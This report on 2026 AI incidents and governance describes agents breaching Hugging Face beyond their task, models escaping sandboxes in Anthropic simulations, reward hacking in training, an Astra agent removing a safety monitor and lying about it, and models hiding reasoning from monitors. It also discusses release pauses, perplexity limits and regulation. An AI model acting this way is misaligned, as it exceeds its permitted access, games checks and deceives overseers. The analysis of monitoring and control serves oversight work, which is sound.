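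Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI only if staff had acted on it. The company says that its current system, which monitors the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the staff on call had already received an alarm two weeks before the attack, understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025 when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. In both cases somebody noticed a problem, but no company rule required OpenAI to stop in response.

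### Whether the models or the companies were at fault

Some people think the main problem is the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" when giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence. The agents' reasoning supports her view. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they wanted to help the other agents and thought the results would be useful. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part, so a single unusual run cannot explain the behaviour.

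Anthropic's later experiments are also evidence against the models. It built a simulation in which a model could complete its task only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so nobody knows how often they would attack a real company.

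Others blame the incidents mainly on poor programming and security practice. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The alarms in June and July are strong evidence for this view, as is Anthropic's open connection. OpenAI also found that the models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. These were the company's own preliminary experiments, but they suggest that the same model can be much safer in a better setting.

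Even the models' conduct was partly a result of how the companies trained them. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for a perfect answer. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs behind the research model. Without intending to teach the model to break rules, its engineers had set tasks that rewarded it for doing so.

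Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that careless training can produce the kind of conduct seen in July, though it does not show that careless training was the only cause. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more common during training.

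Poor security let the agents reach real companies, but gaps that might once have gone unnoticed led to attacks because of how the models behaved. Sealed sandboxes and alert staff would be enough from now on if security practice were the only problem. But if models keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, a sandbox that holds today's model may not hold the next one, and a developer that was ready for its last model could be unready for its new one without having become any more careless.

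### Repairs and outside checks

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. OpenAI had already stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It also removed the shared software service from its test environment and began adding separate layers of network controls so that agents would have to defeat several at once.

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alarm and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, since staff had confirmed that the alarm was real. OpenAI was still building some of the other measures when it published its report, including a tool to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

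Anthropic installed a program that watches tests as they run, blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Testers should tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, so that a model that finds a connection still has a clear instruction not to use it. Mythos 5 was falsely told that it had no internet access, and had to reconcile that statement with the connection it found.

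Some of Anthropic's monitoring is still unreliable. When the company tested its live monitor on the July incidents, it caught the behaviour. But another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Outsiders have checked much less than the companies have announced. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigators should also ask whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes. Its own investigation at OpenAI did not cover this, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude the safeguards, the company's response and its planned fixes. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but a hired adviser is less independent than METR, which took no fee.

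In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. They describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested only minor changes, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Neither this review nor the investigation at OpenAI tested whether the new barriers work.

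A separate METR investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has better terms. The agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, gives METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research was not part of that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

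## GPT-6.1 Astra and the Claude releases paused in November 2026

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back partly because of what the models might do. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI shelved one new model, while Anthropic delayed releasing its newest models, letting its staff use one of them, and training the next. The reasons they gave concerned the models, the safeguards and the companies' own security. Neither company tied a release to how well schools, hospitals or courts had prepared.

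### OpenAI's two Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but let only selected testers use its strongest cyber functions. Anthropic had made a similar split between Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned system so far. In one of the company's own tests of how safely models use a computer, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra began to recognise that it was being watched and changed its explanations in response. This makes the 3.4% figure less reassuring, because Astra may have recognised that test too. OpenAI did find that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning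 during complex tasks. In October, the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its own researchers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had become stricter. Either way, OpenAI stopped this launch because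 of its staff's doubts, whereas it had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite staff doubts.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, along with GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked an OpenAI model second on its index of ability. OpenAI had a newer Astra on sale within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1. That would be a good outcome if engineers used the time to fix the fault, but a test of ability can't show whether they did.

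Some outside experts suspect that the companies' warnings also serve their business. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the views on AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations also play a large part. OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper open-weight rivals, many of them Chinese. A September report from Mozilla put these rivals just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Laws that slowed them would help OpenAI and Anthropic. The suspicion is more convincing when applied to the companies' calls for legislation than to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because that decision deprived OpenAI of a product it had planned to sell.

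### Anthropic's three delays

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed three steps to slow AI development, though he did not ask anyone to stop training models. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* lists the steps as independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among leading developers, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

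On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argued that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also described what Anthropic had already delayed. News reports often treated these delays as one. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says that a model's release was delayed by six weeks, but that delay applied to the training of the next model.

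| What Anthropic delayed | How long | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models, its most capable ones | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Blocking harmful requests more reliably |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Amodei gave no dates | More tests, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model, the stage in which it learns general patterns | From November to January, or longer if needed | Protecting the model's parameters from theft and improving its alignment |

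The pause in general release is mainly a defence against misuse. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In April, Anthropic had set much the same condition for models like Mythos Preview, and nine weeks later it declared that the condition had been met.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay announced the pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions recent updates to both lines. Either the pause began after 9 November or Anthropic did not count these updates as new frontier models.

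The delay to pretraining is more unusual because it comes before there is a model to test. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues it had found in its internal systems, a number that Amodei called representative of what AI was finding across the industry. Many of these issues may have been minor, but they suggest that Anthropic's security needed work before it trained a model even more worth stealing.

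Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of it. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods before the training run begins. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's trading can have many causes, but the rise gives no sign that the delay seriously harmed the company.

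### A common limit based on perplexity

Anthropic set its own conditions for ending these delays, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common ones. In September he wrote that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary, but that he thought broader intervention was needed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

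On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The tester then checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

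Log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of the probability given to each correct token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would score about 1.39, one that always gave it one in two would score about 0.69, and one that predicted perfectly would score 0.

OpenAI published its models' scores on a sample of its internal code kept out of training. The first, second and fourth columns of the table come from The Vanguard USA and from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column is each score converted into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

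| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
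| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

The differences look small, but Pachocki says OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once they reached about 0.76. He thinks a similar jump is plausible in AI research. He warned that AI could help make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts it shows that lower perplexity was the cause, since many things about the models were improving at once. He also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and teaching models to reason in steps before they answer. A limit based only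 on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and three others in a passage that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. It is the most serious of the four, because a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable without improving its score. He has not specified the "other measurements" that would have to detect this.

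Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose the logarithms for one short program add up to −240. If a developer's software splits the program into 240 tokens, the model scores 1.0. With 300 shorter tokens and the same total, it scores 0.8, although its predictions are no better. Microsoft's model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could report a comparable score only because it had OpenAI's test data and splits text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. That would correct for the splitting, but developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

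Pachocki's other two points are about where to set a limit. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, so nobody knows in advance which ability will appear at which score. Perplexity also has a lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows what that score is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger jumps in ability.

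Researchers had criticised perplexity before Pachocki proposed using it for safety. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that it can be a poor way to choose between models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy. This matters less for Pachocki's purpose, since he wants to know when a developer is approaching dangerous abilities, and a model can be dangerous while still making mistakes. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on.

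For now, perplexity is more useful as a warning about one company's progress than as a limit on the whole industry. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he leaves open exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. A developer that reached the limit could therefore claim that its existing monitors were good enough.

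### Models that employees fear to release

Two days after Pachocki's proposal, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these safely. Some employees thought engineers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

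The sources were worried about controlling the models. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced models were reportedly hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

The report does not establish how common these fears are. The sources are anonymous, the companies employ thousands of people, and those most worried may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. But OpenAI found signs of the same problem with monitoring in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, and both companies have held models back. The main disagreement is over whether more time would produce a solution. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with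 how severe the risks were.

Some people at the companies want to keep the strongest models in-house and give outsiders only products made with them. This already happens in mathematics. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that was produced with an unreleased Claude model, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because experts can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. A company that buys a large program written by such a model would find it much harder to rule out a hidden fault.

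### Whether a model is safer inside the company

An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Whether that is true depends on the danger. If criminals might use a model to attack hospitals, keeping it internal protects the hospitals unless someone steals it. The risk of such misuse was the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. If the model might act against its developer's wishes, internal deployment gives it access to valuable targets, including the company's source code and the systems that train and monitor other models. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

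A model that is unsafe for the public for this second reason is also unsafe for AI research. A hidden flaw in a customer's program harms that customer and perhaps the customer's users, but if the model puts such a flaw in the code that trains or monitors the next model, it could pass its own faults on to that model and affect everyone who uses it.

This argument has good replies. A developer's staff are better than most customers at spotting odd behaviour, can limit what a model has access to, and make far fewer requests than the public. They may also need strong models to work on safety. But internal use could still be more dangerous if each failure did enough extra damage. If staff used a model a thousandth as often as the public would, and failures were equally likely to go unnoticed, each internal failure would have to do more than a thousand times the damage. Nobody can estimate well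 how much more damage an internal failure would do, so a developer that distrusts a model should at least keep it away from the code for training and monitoring its successors.

Anthropic at first kept models from the public without slowing its research. In August it had no plan to release an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That month it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July and that two more unreleased models, Models 3 and 4, had followed by October.

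In a report published on 5 November, METR examined how much such models were helping Anthropic. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this figure is also very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff using the strongest model estimated their own productivity gains at up to twelvefold. METR considered this very weak evidence because they had answered quickly and a gain in one person's speed is not the same as a gain in the company's. Even on the lower estimates, withholding a model from customers does little to slow AI development if researchers can still use it to build the next one.

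Anthropic's restrictions on internal deployment are therefore a better response to a badly behaved model than the pause in general release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable. Two weeks gives testers a chance to find serious faults, but the delay will protect nobody if Anthropic then uses the model regardless of what they find.

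### What people cannot prepare for

When a company keeps its strongest models in-house, the public also loses time to adapt. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment was that people learn to live with AI by using each model as it appears. By the end of November, Model 2 was about four months old and the public had not used it. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in four months as it used to in eight, so the next Claude model released could be a much bigger step than people expect.

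Outsiders may not notice that AI is improving faster. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. While a capability remains secret, the adaptation buffer shrinks and others lose time they could have used to prepare.

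However, people don't always need access to a model to prepare for it. Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and a hospital could respond to the card by tightening its logins. But a teacher who wants to know which homework a model can do has to try it or rely on somebody who has. A developer that withholds a model should therefore publish what the model can do and, if it is safe enough for limited access, let a few schools, hospitals and security teams test it under supervision. People may have little time to prepare in any case. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis wrote that Google, which had just released Gemini 4 Neon, was still speeding up its releases.

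### Checking the pauses from outside

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic has put a new model on sale, but they cannot tell whether a model was otherwise ready, how the classifiers performed, or whether pretraining would really have begun in November. A company could present a delay as a safety measure even if it had needed the time anyway.

Anthropic's own documents leave it free to change course. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, which states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This shows that Anthropic was unwilling to be held to the delays, though it does not prove that they are insincere, since companies write such sentences to avoid being sued by investors. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* similarly criticizes the company's February 2026 safety policy for dropping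 a commitment that could have stopped a release and substituting published goals that Anthropic itself grades. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The embedded evaluators are Anthropic's best answer to these doubts. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them and reports that they have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They could use it to inspect the classifier results, the records of who used the restricted model, and when pretraining began. None appears to have published findings on the three delays by the end of November. Mowshowitz also argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

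METR's report on Anthropic's research shows the value and the limits of such access. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR found that development had sped up, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

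Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He added that the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators started and was separate from their work. His worry about helping others is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up development would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But it does not apply to every kind of result, and OpenAI published its perplexity scores even though they showed competitors how far it had progressed.

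Confirming a delay would reveal much less than explaining a speed-up. Without describing any training methods, an evaluator could report when pretraining began, how widely staff had used the restricted model, and whether the classifiers had met their standard before the next release. The report would be convincing only if Anthropic gave up the right to remove unfavourable findings.

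## Rules that test people and institutions as well as models

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in the autumn of 2026, they considered the models, their safeguards and their own security. Legara and colleagues start with the people who will use a tool. *Beyond Model Readiness* proposes an institutional readiness assessment to determine whether an institution, such as a school system, is ready to use a given AI tool at a given scale. Engineers would still test the model separately.

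### What an institution has to show

The assessment covers five areas.

| Area | What the institution should have | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and daily work | Someone with the authority to approve the tool, a training plan for staff, and a timetable that fits the service | The tool works, but nobody may use it or staff don't know how |
| Data | Data that represent the people the tool will assess, and permission to collect and share them | The model does well in development, then stalls for lack of data |
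| Human oversight | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the tool, and somewhere to refer people who need help | Review becomes a formality, and harmful results reach people |
| Money | A budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The tool stops when the project's first funding ends |
| Law | A legal basis for using the data, rules on consent, and a way to challenge a result | Legal disputes delay or suspend the tool |

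Legara and colleagues deliberately don't add these up into a score. An institution with no legal right to share the data should stop, but one with too few trained operators can still run a small pilot. A team of engineers, compliance staff, frontline workers and an outside reviewer would make the assessment before the pilot and revisit it at each later decision.

The idea grew out of two projects in one country's public schools. One produced a tool that estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that staff can refer children who may need help. Its developers visited a school, collected data and had an early model within two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took over six months longer, because they had to arrange approval and access at each one and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the tool. Wider use depends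 on whether the new data represent enough of the country's pupils, whether qualified staff can see the children the tool flags, and whether schools can introduce it at the start of a school year.

Referral matters because flagged children still need to be seen by a nurse. Suppose a district screens 10,000 pupils, the tool flags 800, and the district's nurses can see 100 a month. The last child waits eight months, which is most of a school year. If half of the flags are false alarms, a model that avoided them would cut that wait to four months, but so would doubling the number of nurses, so the district needs to know which it can do sooner.

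The obstacles in this project are partly technical, although Legara and colleagues call them institutional. A model trained on children from a few schools may give wrong results for children elsewhere. That is a fault in the model, even though engineers could fix it only with data from the school system.

The other tool analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a plan for keeping the project going when the leadership changed. The rules on consent and storage had to be settled before anyone decided who could refer a child, because they determined which staff could legally see a score.

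The two projects are weak evidence for the assessment. Legara and colleagues derived the five areas from them, so the same projects can't also test those areas. Neither tool has reached wide use, so nobody knows whether institutions that pass the assessment do better than those that fail. All three researchers work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre and describe the projects without identifying them, which makes their account hard to check. They acknowledge that independent teams would have to try the assessment in other sectors and countries.

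Like the two engineering scales, the assessment assumes a tool with a known use. OpenAI could not have assessed every school that might use ChatGPT, but a school could have assessed itself before using ChatGPT in its teaching.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

The European Union has tried a much broader requirement. Since February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act has applied to companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them at work. It originally required them to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, meaning the skills to make informed decisions about AI.

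In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting this duty and having governments encourage training instead. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the Commission thought smaller companies might struggle to comply. The European Parliament wanted to keep a softer version, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the final law follows the Parliament's wording almost exactly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls this an "obligation of means".

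National authorities check compliance, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, a commercial guide, adds that each country sets its own penalties and that an internal record of training is enough to comply. An employer might therefore meet the requirement by holding a course and recording it, even if nobody learned anything.

There is little evidence that the duty has changed practice. The EU's AI Office has collected more than 40 examples of literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. These show that some organisations train their staff, but not whether the duty prompted the training or whether staff now catch more mistakes. An employer could test whether staff catch more mistakes by giving them AI answers with planted errors before and after a course and counting how many they find each time.

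The duty also leaves out many people who need protection. A law firm whose lawyers use ChatGPT has to support their training, which might have helped Steven Schwartz, who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case. But nobody has to train a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a headache, or a company's staff who receive fraudulent emails that a criminal wrote with AI.

### Rules for models and their developers

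Most other rules and proposals require the developer to show that it or its model is ready. The table compares them with the two approaches above.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show readiness | To whom | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional readiness assessment (proposed) | The institution that will use the tool | Its own decision-makers | No use, or only a pilot |
| EU literacy duty | Organisations that supply AI or use it at work | National authorities | A penalty that depends on the country |
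| EU rules on general-purpose models | The developer | The European Commission | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Illinois's SB 315 and similar state laws | The developer | The state and the public | The developer may have to answer for breaking the law, but still decides whether to release |
| Amodei's five principles (proposed) | The developer | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government could block release, internal use or training |

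The EU regulates general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so an order to withdraw one could easily come after people had started to rely on it.

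The Omnibus also strengthened the EU's control over products by making its AI Office generally responsible for supervising those built by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Cuatrecasas lists on-site inspections and fines among the Office's powers. Supervising products as well as models is useful because the same model can behave very differently in different products, as OpenAI found when it compared its test agents with its commercial software.

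In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with earlier laws in California and New York as transparency legislation, which he says aims to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. The Illinois law also provides for audits. An auditor can determine whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, but the framework may not promise much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers increasingly rely on these documents and examines what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept a separate policy. He worries that a company could meet such a law on paper while making its real decisions elsewhere.

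Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. In June 2026 he proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to Quartz (2026), the tests would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how regulators treat aircraft.

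Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the proposal on 10 June. Two days later, the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic says it received no detailed reasons. The suspension shows why Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. A power to block models is much easier to trust if the government has to publish its reasons and the developer can respond to them.

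On 30 November Amodei expanded the proposal into five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out one by one:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
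3. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
5. The law would limit how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shorter period. Under the fifth principle, the government could stop training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

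The principles fit the July break-ins better than the June proposal did, because they cover internal use. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports two criticisms. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported, an industry draft from October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock's doubt is reasonable, and Anthropic could answer it by supporting a bill that contains Amodei's principles.

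Even if Congress adopted all five principles, the principles would not test whether society was prepared. A developer could pass every test while hospitals still had old software and no plan for an attack.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think release dates matter less than both sides of this debate assume. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a model from the slower work of building products with it, persuading people to use them and reorganising institutions around them. Factories took almost forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and regulators want evidence before relying on AI.

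If they are right, society has more time than the speed of new releases suggests, and much safety work should happen where people use AI. Their example is a persuasive email. A model can't distinguish a shop owner's request from a fraudster's, so email filters and alert staff are a better defence than refusals by the model. The school screening tool fits their argument well, because the developers had an early model in two months and then spent far longer getting access to more schools.

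The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor seems to be how quickly people took up chatbots, since ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. They reply that counting users exaggerates the change, and cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. The survey is old, but it is still useful to distinguish using AI from relying on it, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has not handed over an important decision.

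But people can make important decisions with a chatbot before their institution has adopted one. Schwartz did so at his law firm, and his client and the court had to deal with the consequences.

A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that spends five years deciding whether to buy an AI system avoids that system's mistakes in the meantime, but the delay doesn't protect it from criminals who use AI to attack its computers. If the hospital is as slow to update its software as it is to buy AI, that slowness makes it an easier target. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing.

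Their view is therefore most convincing for uses that an institution can refuse, such as automated diagnosis or marking. The release date still matters for attacks by outsiders, because it affects how long defenders have to prepare. It matters much less for accidents at a developer, which can happen without a release.

### Whether anyone can certify that society is ready

Some critics would reject any rule that makes a release depend on society's readiness, because nobody can certify that a whole society is ready. No single authority speaks for schools, courts, hospitals and a billion users, and nobody has agreed how much preparation is enough. An opponent of AI could block a release indefinitely by pointing to any institution that was not ready. A company or government that wanted a release could cite a few training courses and declare the standard met.

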